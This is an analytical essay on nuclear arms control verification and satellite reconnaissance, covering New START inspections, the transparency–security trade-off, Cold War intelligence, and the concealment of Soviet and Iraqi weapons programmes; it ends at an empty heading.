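The treaty had few rules for warheads once they were off their missiles. A country destroying a mobile missile had to remove the warheads first, but could then do what it liked with them, according to *START I*, the American government's article-by-article legal analysis.

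### One New START inspection

New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains that the treaty counted the actual number of warheads on each missile but counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry.

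The two sides exchanged updated data every six months and put identifiers on all their missiles and heavy bombers. They no longer kept inspectors at factory gates. Instead, a country had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuelled missile left its factory, so that the other side's satellites could watch.

Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. To check a missile in a Russian silo, for example, the United States gave at least 32 hours' notice that a team was coming, but did not say where it would go. The team named the base within four hours of landing in Russia.

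Russia then had an hour to restrict activity at the base. After that, nobody could remove missiles, mobile launchers or any container large enough to hide one, and crews could not open closed silos or start work on warheads. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) notes that an hour was often long enough for Russia to drive its mobile launchers out of a base, and that American inspectors saw this happen.

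At the base the team chose one missile. New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities* let the inspectors confirm they were at the right silo by comparing its declared coordinates with a satellite navigation reading. From within about 50 metres, they watched the silo door open and kept the rim in view while the crew removed the missile's front section, which holds the warheads. They could also look inside the crew's vehicles to make sure nobody was taking warheads away.

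The crew covered the warheads before showing them. The inspectors counted the bumps under the cover and compared the total with the number Russia had declared for that missile.

If the Russians said that one of the objects was not nuclear, the Americans could ask for a neutron test, because the plutonium in a warhead gives off neutrons. The escorts first measured the background radiation at least 50 metres away. The test limit was normally the background count plus four times its square root, so a background of 100 gave a limit of 140. Random variation in such a count is usually about the size of its square root, so a harmless object would very rarely exceed the limit by chance.

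Each inspection covered one missile out of hundreds, but the host did not know in advance which one. If a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start* reports that Edward Warner, the US defence secretary's representative in the negotiations, told senators that inspections would help deter cheating for this reason.

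### The transparency–security trade-off

An inspector who counts warheads may also learn how a base is guarded or how quickly its crews work. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off, in which enough access to prove compliance may also reveal how to attack or outdo the inspected party. They argue that this trade-off is the main reason arms control agreements are so rare.

In their model, one state may secretly build weapons and another state watches it. The watcher can offer the first state better terms in their disputes in return for restraint. If it catches the other state cheating, the deal ends and both get what they would have had without one, which may mean an arms race or a war. When the watcher can monitor only from outside, for example by satellite, a deal is possible if and only if:

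δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W−V)

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | The value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period | 0.95 |
| λ | The chance that one period of secret arming succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | The chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded | to find |
| S | What the two states gain in total from having a deal | 2 |
| k | The cost of one period of secret arming | 0.1 |
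| W | What the cheater can expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons | W−V = 10 |
| V | What the cheater gets if the deal collapses before then | (see W) |

The left side is the most that a cheater can expect to lose. The deal ends if the arming succeeds, because everyone then knows about the new weapons. It also ends if the arming fails but the watcher detects the attempt. The probability that the deal ends is therefore λ + τ(1−λ). The right side is the expected gain from cheating, minus its cost.

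With the example values, the right side is −0.1 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.85. The left side is 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 2, or 0.19 + 1.71τ. τ must therefore be at least 0.66 ÷ 1.71, so the watcher must detect at least about 39 percent of unsuccessful attempts in each period.

Slower weapons are easier to limit. If λ falls to 0.05, the watcher needs to detect only about 16 percent of attempts, which helps explain why satellites were good enough for monitoring silos. If λ stays at 0.1 but W−V rises to 15, the watcher needs to detect about 66 percent. Similarly, Coe and Vaynman expect a complete ban on nuclear weapons to need closer monitoring than a limit of 100, because a few secret weapons matter more when the other side has none.

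Inspectors can raise τ when satellites are not enough. If they learned only whether the other state was arming, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But suppose what they learn also helps the watcher in a conflict. In the example, the disputed issues are worth 1 per period, so all later periods together are worth 19 today. Without a deal, the watcher could expect 14. The other state could expect 4, or 14 if it had the new weapons.

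Suppose inspectors would detect 90 percent of attempts, but what they learned would raise the watcher's prospects in a conflict to 15.2 and lower the other state's to 3. The first condition would then require about 50 percent detection, which the inspectors easily achieve.

The inspecting state could use what it had learned to start a conflict in the next period, which is worth 0.95 × 15.2 = 14.44 today. The inspected state could expel the inspectors and start arming, which is worth −0.1 + 0.95 × (0.1 × 14 + 0.9 × 4) = 4.65. The two states would therefore need at least 19.09 in total to stay in the deal, but only 19 is available. If inspections left the inspecting state's value from a conflict at 14, they would need only 17.95, and the deal could hold.

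### Evidence for the trade-off

Coe and Vaynman test the model on the interwar arms talks, the Cold War and the weapons inspections in Iraq. In the 1920s and 1930s the naval powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty thought it would soon hear of any new one from some source.

The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory making airliners could switch to bombers, so such limits would have needed inspectors. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have exposed how low its military stocks were. It feared exposure to France as much as to an enemy, because France might then stop believing its promise of help against a German attack.

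Coe and Vaynman's explanation of SALT I is less convincing. They credit better satellites for the Soviet Union's acceptance in 1972 of a missile freeze similar to one it had refused in 1964. Satellites did improve, but the Soviet Union had also gone from about 220 ICBM launchers, finished and unfinished, in October 1963 to more than 1,500 by 1972. Moscow had good reason to refuse a freeze that would have left it far behind and accept one that left it ahead in launchers, regardless of what American satellites could see.

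The INF talks fit the model better. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States asked for inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused because it believed the Americans would use them to study its other weapons. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept their own proposal either, because Soviet inspectors could have visited plants working on stealth technology and radar. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans proposed access to only one production facility. This arrangement would have allowed some cheating, but both governments judged it safe enough.

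### Was domestic politics more important?

Other scholars think that domestic politics has been the main obstacle to arms control, and the INF debate offers evidence for this. In August 1987, when agreement was close, Dewey (1987) insisted on very strict verification in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. Such a demand can come from real fear of cheating or be a respectable way to block a treaty.

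Coe and Vaynman reply that such critics have influence only because inspections strict enough to satisfy them would be too dangerous to accept. That may explain why Washington dropped "anytime, anywhere" inspections, but it explains Moscow's decisions less well. By Coe and Vaynman's own account, Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspections because they decided that the military was resisting them mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The leaders' view of the risk changed even though what inspectors could learn at a missile plant had not changed much. Politics therefore affected how serious the trade-off seemed.

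The model best explains which weapons a treaty covers and how the parties check them. It explains less well when governments want a treaty, as the end of New START showed.

### The end of New START

Inspections stopped during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. He complained that the West wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia while still seeking access to its nuclear facilities. This fits the trade-off, because inspections look more dangerous when the inspecting country is arming your opponent in a war. But Moscow also had a political motive. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that it refused to return to the treaty until the United States ended its support for Ukraine.

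Some people called New START a "zombie" treaty after this, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. American intelligence could still monitor much of the Russian force. In January 2025 the State Department said with high confidence that Russia had not undertaken any large-scale activity above the treaty limits. It was less sure about warheads, saying that Russia had probably been close to the limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. Satellites and other intelligence could rule out a large build-up, but not a few extra warheads.

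In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for one year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but he never accepted it. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving no treaty limit on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces for the first time since 1972. Washington probably let the offer lapse because the Trump administration wanted a new agreement that included China. The trade-off cannot explain the decision, since the offer involved no inspections.

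China, Russia and the United States discussed nuclear weapons at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not agree on any limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds yet to speak of renewed dialogue on nuclear arms control, according to Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению* (2026).

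The United States and Russia could now add many warheads without building new launchers. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could go from 400 warheads on its ICBMs to as many as 800, mostly by putting three on missiles that now carry one. Russia could add about 400 to its ICBMs. The work would take time, and neither country is likely to load every missile fully.

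### What satellites can count now

Morić and Korda argue that satellites alone can still count most launchers. Digging a silo like those for the American Minuteman missile brings up about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. Submarines come into port, bombers park at air bases, and mobile launchers return to known garrisons. Radar satellites can image all of these at night and through cloud.

Much of this no longer requires a government satellite. Companies sell images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, which is enough to tell types of missile vehicle apart by their size and number of axles, but not always enough to see whether a launcher is loaded. For example, one commercial image of a submarine with five hatches open shows a bump in each tube that could be a missile canister or a seal to keep water out.

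American government satellites are better. In August 2019 Trump posted a secret photograph of a failed Iranian rocket launch, and outside analysts worked out that it probably came from a KH-11 with a resolution of at least 10 centimetres. Morić and Korda think images from such a satellite could probably show whether an open silo held a missile, if the weather was good and nobody had put a decoy inside.

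Satellites can also photograph crews loading a silo. A study from 2000 estimated that loading a Russian SS-18 took about 12 hours and needed cranes and other heavy vehicles, which even fairly coarse images can show. The other side would have to photograph the silo more than once every 12 hours to be confident of seeing the work.

Morić and Korda propose that governments help each other monitor their missiles by satellite. Each could choose some of the other's silos and ask for the doors to be open when a satellite passed over, or for a missile's warheads to be uncovered. The images could not distinguish real warheads from dummies, but they could establish an upper limit on the number of real ones. This would avoid sending inspectors onto bases, but governments would still have to agree on the procedure, and they are not negotiating.

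China has never accepted limits on its nuclear forces or inspections of them, so outsiders have to rely on what they can see. In the summer of 2021, several teams of analysts used commercial satellite images to find hundreds of new ICBM silos under construction in northern China. The first report, at the end of June, described more than 100 in the western desert. Korda helped find a second field, which he and a colleague announced in July, and another analyst reported a third in August. American intelligence probably knew about many of the silos already, but the commercial images allowed anyone to count them.

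Counting the silos did not show how many missiles China would put in them. It might fill them all, or move a small number of missiles among them so that an attacker would have to target every silo. If there were 300 silos, China could have 30 warheads in them by loading 30 silos with single-warhead missiles, or 900 by loading all of them with three-warhead missiles.

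## Did satellite reconnaissance make war less likely?

The United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, and several scholars partly credit reconnaissance satellites. They argue that an attacker must first load bombers, fuel missiles or move troops, and cannot count on surprise if satellites are likely to photograph these preparations. Satellites also let planners estimate roughly how many missiles the other side has, so they have less reason to build for the worst case and alarm their rival. A government that can use satellites to check an arms agreement can also accept limits it would otherwise refuse.

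The SALT agreements are good evidence that satellites made limits possible. Their effect on worst-case planning is harder to establish. Muszyński-Sulima points out that American defence spending fell as a share of the economy from about 1962 until the build-up in Vietnam. He adds that the number of American strategic weapons began to fall, but his figures show a shift from bombers to missiles. Between 1964 and 1965, bombers fell from 1,100 to 800, while ICBMs rose from 860 to 935.

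In 1964 the CIA thought that being watched restrained the Soviet Union. It believed Moscow had given up on matching the American arsenal, partly out of "recognition that the US would detect and match or overmatch such an effort". Five years later the Soviet Union had about 1,000 ICBM launchers, and its leaders had built the silos knowing that American satellites would photograph them.

The Cuban missile crisis gives mixed evidence on whether satellites prevented surprise. Moscow knew about the satellites in 1962 but still tried to put missiles in Cuba secretly. The United States launched a CORONA satellite on 29 September to photograph the island, but cloud covered it, and a U-2 discovered the missiles two weeks later. Satellites were more useful once the crisis had begun. Their photographs of Eastern Europe showed that some of Moscow's allies were raising their forces' readiness only slightly.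 Kennedy's advisers concluded that the Soviet Union was not preparing for a major war, and the historian Ernest May thought this helped steady their nerves.

### Gaddis and the long peace

The American historian John Lewis Gaddis made the best-known case for the satellites in his 1987 book *The Long Peace*. He wanted to explain why the two superpowers had avoided a direct war for four decades despite their hostility. Macleod (2011), in *An assessment of Gaddis' suggestion that MAD secured a ‘long peace'*, quotes his view that satellites let them judge each other's capabilities "to a degree that is totally unprecedented" among great powers. (MAD is mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked.)

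Gaddis gave almost as much weight to the custom of tolerating each other's satellites. He thought the Soviet Union wanted to be able to destroy American satellites in a war but was willing to tolerate them until then. Under this custom, each government can expect to keep seeing the other's forces, and would have good reason to be alarmed if its satellites were suddenly attacked.

Gaddis also credited other causes. Nuclear weapons made it hard for any leader to be optimistic about a war. Only two great powers had to manage the rivalry, and they were far apart and depended little on each other's economies. Both had also moderated their ideological aims. Because there was only one Cold War, there is no way to test whether these causes would have been enough to prevent war without satellites.

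The dates give his argument little support. The superpowers also avoided war with each other between 1945 and 1960, through the Berlin blockade and the Korean War, when the United States knew very little about Soviet forces. The Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous of the Cold War, came two years after the first successful reconnaissance satellite. But the earlier peace may have been easier to keep, because neither side then had hundreds of missiles that could arrive in half an hour.

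Gaddis was also mistaken about which satellites had supplied the intelligence. CORONA was still secret in 1987, so he based his account on Samos, a short-lived American programme that produced little intelligence. This mistake affects the details more than the argument, since Moscow tolerated CORONA just as he thought it had tolerated Samos.

### Testing the claim on many pairs of states

In *Spying from Space* (2021), the political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke looked for the same effect in a much larger set of cases. They recorded which states had reconnaissance satellites between 1950 and 2010 and compared this with data on militarised interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They studied pairs of states, each made up of a potential aggressor and a potential target, and counted only disputes that killed many people.

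They found that a pair was significantly less likely to have such a dispute if either state had satellites, and that the effect was especially strong if both did. "Significantly" here means that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be large or small. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, they reported that the finding held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They also did a limited test of commercial satellite images, available since about 2000, and found some evidence that these reduce aggression too.

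Early and Gartzke argue that satellites make an aggressor less likely to fight, even though they can help an attacker as well as a defender, because they spy openly. A government that learns of a gap in its enemy's defences from a secret agent is tempted to attack before the enemy finds out and closes it. Using the secret as a threat would give it away. Satellites keep working even when everyone knows about them, so a state can use the advantage in negotiations, and its weaker opponent has reason to make concessions instead of fighting.

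Satellite reconnaissance makes war less likely only if both sides have a similar idea of what the satellites can do. Early and Gartzke concede that governments keep the exact capabilities secret. A state that underestimates its rival's satellites may think it can hide an attack, or refuse a concession it would have made if it had known how much they could see.

A more serious difficulty is that states with satellites differ from other states in many ways that affect war. They tend to be rich and powerful, and many have nuclear weapons. Until China recovered its first photographic satellite in 1975, the only pair of states that both had satellites was the United States and the Soviet Union, which also had by far the largest nuclear arsenals. Because satellites and nuclear weapons nearly always occur together, a statistical test has trouble separating their effects.

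Ignoring distance could produce a large error. Macleod cites Paul Diehl's study of disputes between 1816 and 1980, which found that 25 percent of disputes between neighbours became wars, compared with 2 percent of other disputes. Imagine that satellites have no effect, but that only 20 percent of disputes involving satellite owners are between neighbours, compared with 60 percent of other disputes. At Diehl's rates, 6.6 percent of the owners' disputes would become wars (0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 2) and 15.8 percent of the others (0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 2), so satellites would seem to cut the risk by more than half.

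Early and Gartzke adjusted for distance, so this error should not explain their result. But researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured. The link between satellites and international crises also seems to depend heavily on the states' power and the distance between them, so an average over all pairs of states may be a poor guide to two strong neighbours such as India and China.

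Gibler and Little, in *Heterogeneity in the Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2001*, found that the standard list of disputes mixes two kinds of event. Most are military actions by one state against another. The rest began when a state used force against private foreign citizens, for example by seizing a fishing boat, and were listed only because the citizens' government protested. Gibler and Little show that this mixing biases most studies of conflict, and they say in their subtitle that looking only at fatal disputes does not remove the bias. Early and Gartzke's threshold of many deaths probably excludes most seizures of fishing boats, so their study should be less biased than most.

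However, satellites might prevent large wars while making small clashes more common, which a count of deadly disputes alone could miss. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, studied pairs of nuclear-armed states and found that moving from an unstable nuclear balance to a stable one was associated with a 950 percent increase in the probability of a militarised dispute. An increase of that size would raise a 2 percent annual chance of a dispute to 21 percent. One explanation, known as the stability–instability paradox, is that governments take more risks in small conflicts when they are confident that nobody will start a nuclear war. If satellites helped to stabilise the nuclear balance, they may also have encouraged this risk-taking. Trager's result and Early and Gartzke's could both be right, since most militarised disputes kill few people or none.

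### An invasion everyone could see

The Russian invasion of Ukraine tested the theory soon after Early and Gartzke published it. In early 2022, with Russian troops gathering near the border, they wrote in Good Authority, a political science site, that Russia could not take Ukraine by surprise. They thought that without surprise Russia would need a much larger invasion, which "could give Putin pause". They also warned that satellites help show what is happening in international affairs but cannot effectively show why.

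After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Early and Gartzke wrote in 360info that satellites are like security cameras, which generally deter crime even though some people commit crimes in front of them. That is a fair reply, because one war cannot refute a claim about probabilities. But the war shows that losing surprise may not stop an attacker who expects to win without it.

Many observers had seen the photographs and still thought Putin was bluffing. An army gathered to extract concessions looks much like one gathered to invade, and Russia was making demands of NATO at the time. Once the fighting began, satellite images from the United States helped Ukraine find and attack Russian columns, so the images may have done more to make the invasion fail than to discourage it.

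Such images are now far more widely available than during the Cold War. In April 1986, while the Soviet government was playing down the Chernobyl nuclear accident, news programmes showed pictures of the site from an American civilian satellite and a French commercial one. Wilson (2021) cites a US Air Force report that counted 38 countries with reconnaissance or remote-sensing satellites by 2018. A test that ended in 2010 does not cover much of this growth.

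### Photographs as target lists

Satellite photographs that let analysts count missile silos also show an enemy where to aim. Soviet officials had raised the same objection to Open Skies.

Long and Green, in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, argue that experts have badly underestimated how good American intelligence was at finding Soviet weapons. In the 1950s most strategists at RAND thought a counterforce attack was impractical because they believed nobody knew where the Soviet bases were. Their colleague Andrew Marshall had seen better intelligence and knew this was wrong. The Air Force had interviewed more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union and had aerial photographs of many bases. In 1960 Marshall wrote that the Soviets needed six to eight hours to load their bombers, which made them "sitting ducks". CORONA satellites then removed most of the remaining uncertainty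 about fixed targets.

Muszyński-Sulima argues that the United States stopped seriously considering a preventive strike because CORONA's photographs showed that it could retaliate after any attack. The photographs did reassure Americans, but they would also have made a first strike easier. In 1961 the Soviet Union had four ICBM launchers at one complex, so an attacker who knew this would have had very few missiles to destroy. Khrushchev therefore had reason to fear what the Americans knew.

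Later satellites became part of American plans for fighting a war. In an article summarised in the Elliott School's *Hunting the Red Bear* (2024), the historian Aaron Bateman uses newly declassified documents to show that reconnaissance satellites belonged to the Second Offset Strategy, a Pentagon effort to gain an edge over the Soviet Union through advanced technology. According to the Space Policy Institute's *SPI Professor Aaron Bateman Published in The International History Review* (2024), he connects them to a shift towards more flexible targeting with nuclear and conventional weapons. A president who wants to attack a few chosen targets, instead of everything on a list drawn up months earlier, needs recent information about where those targets are. The KH-11 suited this much better than a film satellite because its pictures arrived quickly.

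Bateman's evidence corrects the older view that satellites were purely a stabilising force. He argues that their military use contributed to the competition in space weapons late in the Cold War, which put the satellites that monitored treaty compliance at risk. His evidence does not show that satellites made war more likely overall, because the same spacecraft were also used to check the SALT limits.

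Russian planners still see American satellites this way. They expect the United States to use large groups of satellites, including private ones, to find targets in any war, according to *Taking LEO Off the Board* (2026), a study from FPRI, an American foreign policy institute. This helps explain Russia's work on a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. Space journalist Leonard David quotes Aaron Stein, who wrote the study, as writing that both Soviet and Russian planners treated destroying American satellites as part of the opening of a nuclear war.

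### Hunting submarines and mobile missiles

A country can protect its missiles from satellites by moving them, so strategists have long thought that submarines and mobile missile launchers make a second-strike force secure. Long and Green also dispute this. Soviet submarines with early, short-range missiles had to sail from their northern bases into the Atlantic to get within range of American targets, and on the way they passed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the United States could listen for them.

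The United States tracked Soviet submarines with SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones. Sound travels more slowly as water gets colder with depth, then faster as the pressure rises. This bends sound waves back towards the layer where they travel slowest, so they can cross hundreds of miles without fading much. The microphones gave only a rough position, which American submarines and aircraft used to begin a search. A submarine that found its target might follow it for an entire patrol. American submarines collided with the Soviet submarines they were following at least three times in 1970.

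The United States also spent heavily on tracking Soviet mobile missiles, especially by intercepting radio signals. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have since argued more broadly that better sensors and more accurate weapons are making nuclear forces of every kind easier to destroy, and that moving or hiding missiles therefore protects them less than it used to.

A successful first strike requires more than finding the enemy's weapons. Long and Green take no position on whether an American attack would have worked at any particular time. During the 1960s the Soviet Union built more and stronger silos and cut its forces' response time from hours to minutes. An attacker that could track most of the enemy's submarines would still face retaliation from the rest. The danger is greatest for a country with a small arsenal, because an attacker has fewer weapons to find and less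 to fear if it misses some.

### When knowledge calms and when it alarms

In the earlier example of a state with 100 missiles at fixed sites, about 25 would survive an attack by 200 warheads that each had a 50 percent chance of destroying their target. If better guidance raised that chance to 90 percent, only one would survive on average. The state would then have much more reason to fear a rival's photographs of the sites, even though the photographs would be the same.

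Now suppose only 20 of the 100 missiles are in silos and the other 80 are on submarines. The rival can count the submarines in port but cannot follow them at sea. Even if every warhead hit its target, an attack on the silos would leave 80 missiles. The rival still knows there are 100 missiles, so it doesn't need to build for a worst case, and the owner can let it count them without putting most of them at risk.

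The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Muszyński-Sulima cites, gives two reasons why a government might strike first. It may fear losing the ability to strike if it waits, or it may hope to prevent the other side from retaliating. Knowing how many weapons the enemy has weakens both motives if each side can see that enough weapons would survive an attack, but knowing where vulnerable weapons are strengthens both. Their owner may want to fire them before losing them, and the enemy may want to destroy them before they move.

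A CORONA photograph that arrived days late was useless for attacking a missile vehicle that had since driven away. Sensors that can follow such vehicles continuously count them more accurately, but they also provide the locations needed to attack them.

Satellites that warn of a missile launch pose less of this problem. The first American ones, MIDAS, used infrared sensors to look for the heat of missile engines, and a successor system entered service in the early 1970s. Warning satellites could give bombers time to take off before an attack arrived, but could not locate missiles before launch. *When Is More Actually Less?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that Cold War warning systems seemed stabilising because they detected attacks and did not try to predict them.

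On the Radar, from the same project, suggests asking, among other things, whether a newer sensor helps a state anticipate an enemy's actions, whether it lets the state act first, and whether it creates new military options. A sensor that can follow mobile missiles before launch does all three. Its owner may want it only for warning, but the country whose missiles it follows cannot be sure of that.

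### The war scare of 1983

By the early 1980s each superpower had been photographing the other for about twenty years, and both had a good idea of how many missiles the other had. Soviet leaders nevertheless came to fear that the United States was planning a surprise nuclear attack. Kipp's *From RYaN to Reykjavik* describes the "terrible tensions" of this period.

RYaN was an operation that the Soviet security service, the KGB, began in 1981 to look for signs of such an attack. *Reconnaissance to Prevent a Surprise Attack* (Krasnov, 1977), a secret Soviet article from 1962 that the CIA later translated, had already included a table of signs that an enemy was preparing for war. Under RYaN, officers in Western capitals watched for things like lights on late at night in government offices and unusual efforts to collect blood. A nervous government can read too much into such signs, and officers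 had little to gain by telling Moscow that they had found nothing.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in which headquarters staff practised the steps leading to the use of nuclear weapons. The United States was also about to deploy new missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. Soviet commanders put some of their aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Historians still disagree about how seriously Soviet leaders took the danger.

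The Soviet Union wanted to know whether American leaders meant to use their missiles. More photographs of American silos would not have settled this, because the Soviet Union already knew roughly how many there were. Preparations for an exercise can also look like preparations for war. Kennedy's advisers had faced an easier question in 1962, because the photographs of Eastern Europe showed few preparations of any kind.

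On 26 September, six weeks before the exercise, a Soviet warning satellite had made matters worse by signalling that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more missiles. The satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds, which had also caused false alarms on MIDAS twenty years earlier.

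## Which weapons programmes and groups stayed hidden?

American satellites could photograph the laboratories and factories where the Soviet Union worked on biological weapons, but the photographs did not show what the buildings were for. In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It then expanded its programme, which had begun in 1928. The convention did not provide for inspections. According to lecture slides from the University of Maryland (2013), Britain's draft had included verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed it.

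### The Soviet biological programme

Smithson, in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (2025), counts 40 to 50 sites with about 65,000 staff in the Soviet bioweapons programme. Most of the sites belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug industry, and many of them did make medicines and veterinary products. Unlike a missile silo, which has no civilian use, a fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. Smithson writes that such sites have few outward signs that a satellite could detect, and that telling peaceful work from military work is barely easier inside the building.

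The Soviet Union also hid the programme's purpose from most of the people working in it. Managers told new recruits that the research was civilian, and told scientists with a higher clearance that it was for defence against American germ weapons. Only those cleared above that level learned that it was offensive. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 staff were cleared to know this. Many others guessed, but a foreign spy might have recruited someone who would sincerely deny that the work was offensive.

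In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, the city in the Urals near where Powers's U-2 had come down. American agencies already suspected that a military site there, Compound 19, worked on biological weapons, but the first reports of an accident came six months later, from a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. According to the National Security Archive, analysts then went back to satellite images they had held since the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound.

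Moscow blamed tainted meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, found this plausible and told the Senate so in 1989. He could not investigate in Sverdlovsk until 1992. His team then worked out where the victims had been at the time, and found that nearly all of them had been in a narrow band downwind of Compound 19, a military biological facility. Even proof of a leak in 1979 would not have settled whether the Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, because the convention allowed defensive research.

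Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme from inside. According to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010), the British and American ambassadors protested in May 1990. Three days later James Baker, the American secretary of state, gave Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, a paper on the programme during a drive to the monastery at Zagorsk, a town that also had a military laboratory for viral weapons. Shevardnadze said he would check, but his talking points that August read, "We have no biological weapons."

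Western experts visited some of the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in February 1992. Later that year a second senior defector, Ken Alibek, gave much more detail.

Koblentz (2009) argues that American intelligence on the Soviet biological weapons programme was better than most people think. He is partly right. In the 1980s the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* publicly accused Moscow of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and the American agencies were right about Sverdlovsk when Meselson was wrong. But they underestimated the programme's size, which became clear only after the defections.

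The United States had the opposite problem of proving that it had stopped. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in August 1972 a Soviet delegation toured laboratories that the government was turning over to cancer research. The delegation's leader complained that the visit was superficial. National Defense University's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that KGB officers kept telling Soviet scientists that the American work continued. American agencies had encouraged this belief by feeding Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret programme until 1971, though no known Soviet document shows that the reports influenced Moscow's decision.

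Even with better cameras, it is still hard to tell a laboratory's purpose from satellite images. Russia has never let foreign inspectors into the military laboratory at Sergiyev Posad, formerly Zagorsk. In October 2024 the Washington Post published commercial satellite images of ten new buildings at the site. Experts saw features of laboratories for highly dangerous microbes, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Satellite images show expansion at Soviet-era bioweapons lab in Russia*. The Lowy Institute calls the buildings' purpose unclear. A country needs such laboratories to study vaccines as well as weapons.

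### Iraq before and after 1991

Iraq hid much larger buildings. Coe and Vaynman write that Iraq came very close to acquiring nuclear weapons before the 1991 Gulf War while concealing the extent of its progress from the United States. International inspectors were visiting Iraq's nuclear sites, but only to check the material Iraq had declared. At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, Iraq was building a uranium enrichment plant that used a method the United States had abandoned after the Second World War. Satellites photographed the plant, but analysts were not looking for that method and did not recognise it. Iraq had also buried the power cables and left out the security fence that analysts expected around a nuclear site.

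After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq with much wider powers. In June 1991 one team photographed lorries carrying away uranium enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

Iraq hid most of its biological programme until 1995. Coe and Vaynman attribute the discovery to chance, because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected that August after a family dispute. Smithson credits the inspectors, and the dates partly support her. Inspectors had traced imports of far more bacterial nutrient than Iraqi hospitals could use, and in July, a month before the defection, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. It did not admit putting them into weapons until after the defection.

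By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned programmes, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman explain this by the transparency–security trade-off, since the United States was trying to have Saddam overthrown and inspections could help it do so. The CIA had placed people in inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with plotters. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons also ran Saddam's personal security, and the palaces large enough to conceal a laboratory were also his homes. Almost all the visits Iraq obstructed involved such places. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

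American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of guilt. Their analysts had little direct evidence of continuing programmes, but Iraq had previously concealed weapons so well that the lack of evidence did not surprise them. In October 2002 the analysts concluded that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. A presidential commission later found that they had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments, according to the Arms Control Association.

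Analysts had reason to expect concealment, but a failed search should still have reduced their confidence that a programme existed. Suppose they start out 80 percent sure that it exists, and that one search would find a real programme 40 percent of the time. After one search that finds nothing, the probability should fall to 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2), or about 71 percent. After four independent searches that find nothing, it should be about 34 percent. If they stay at 80 percent, they are treating the failed searches as no evidence at all.

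Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that without the trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and avoided the war. This is doubtful, because the United States invaded in March 2003 even though inspectors had returned the previous November, entered some of the palaces and found no banned stockpiles.

### Aum Shinrikyo

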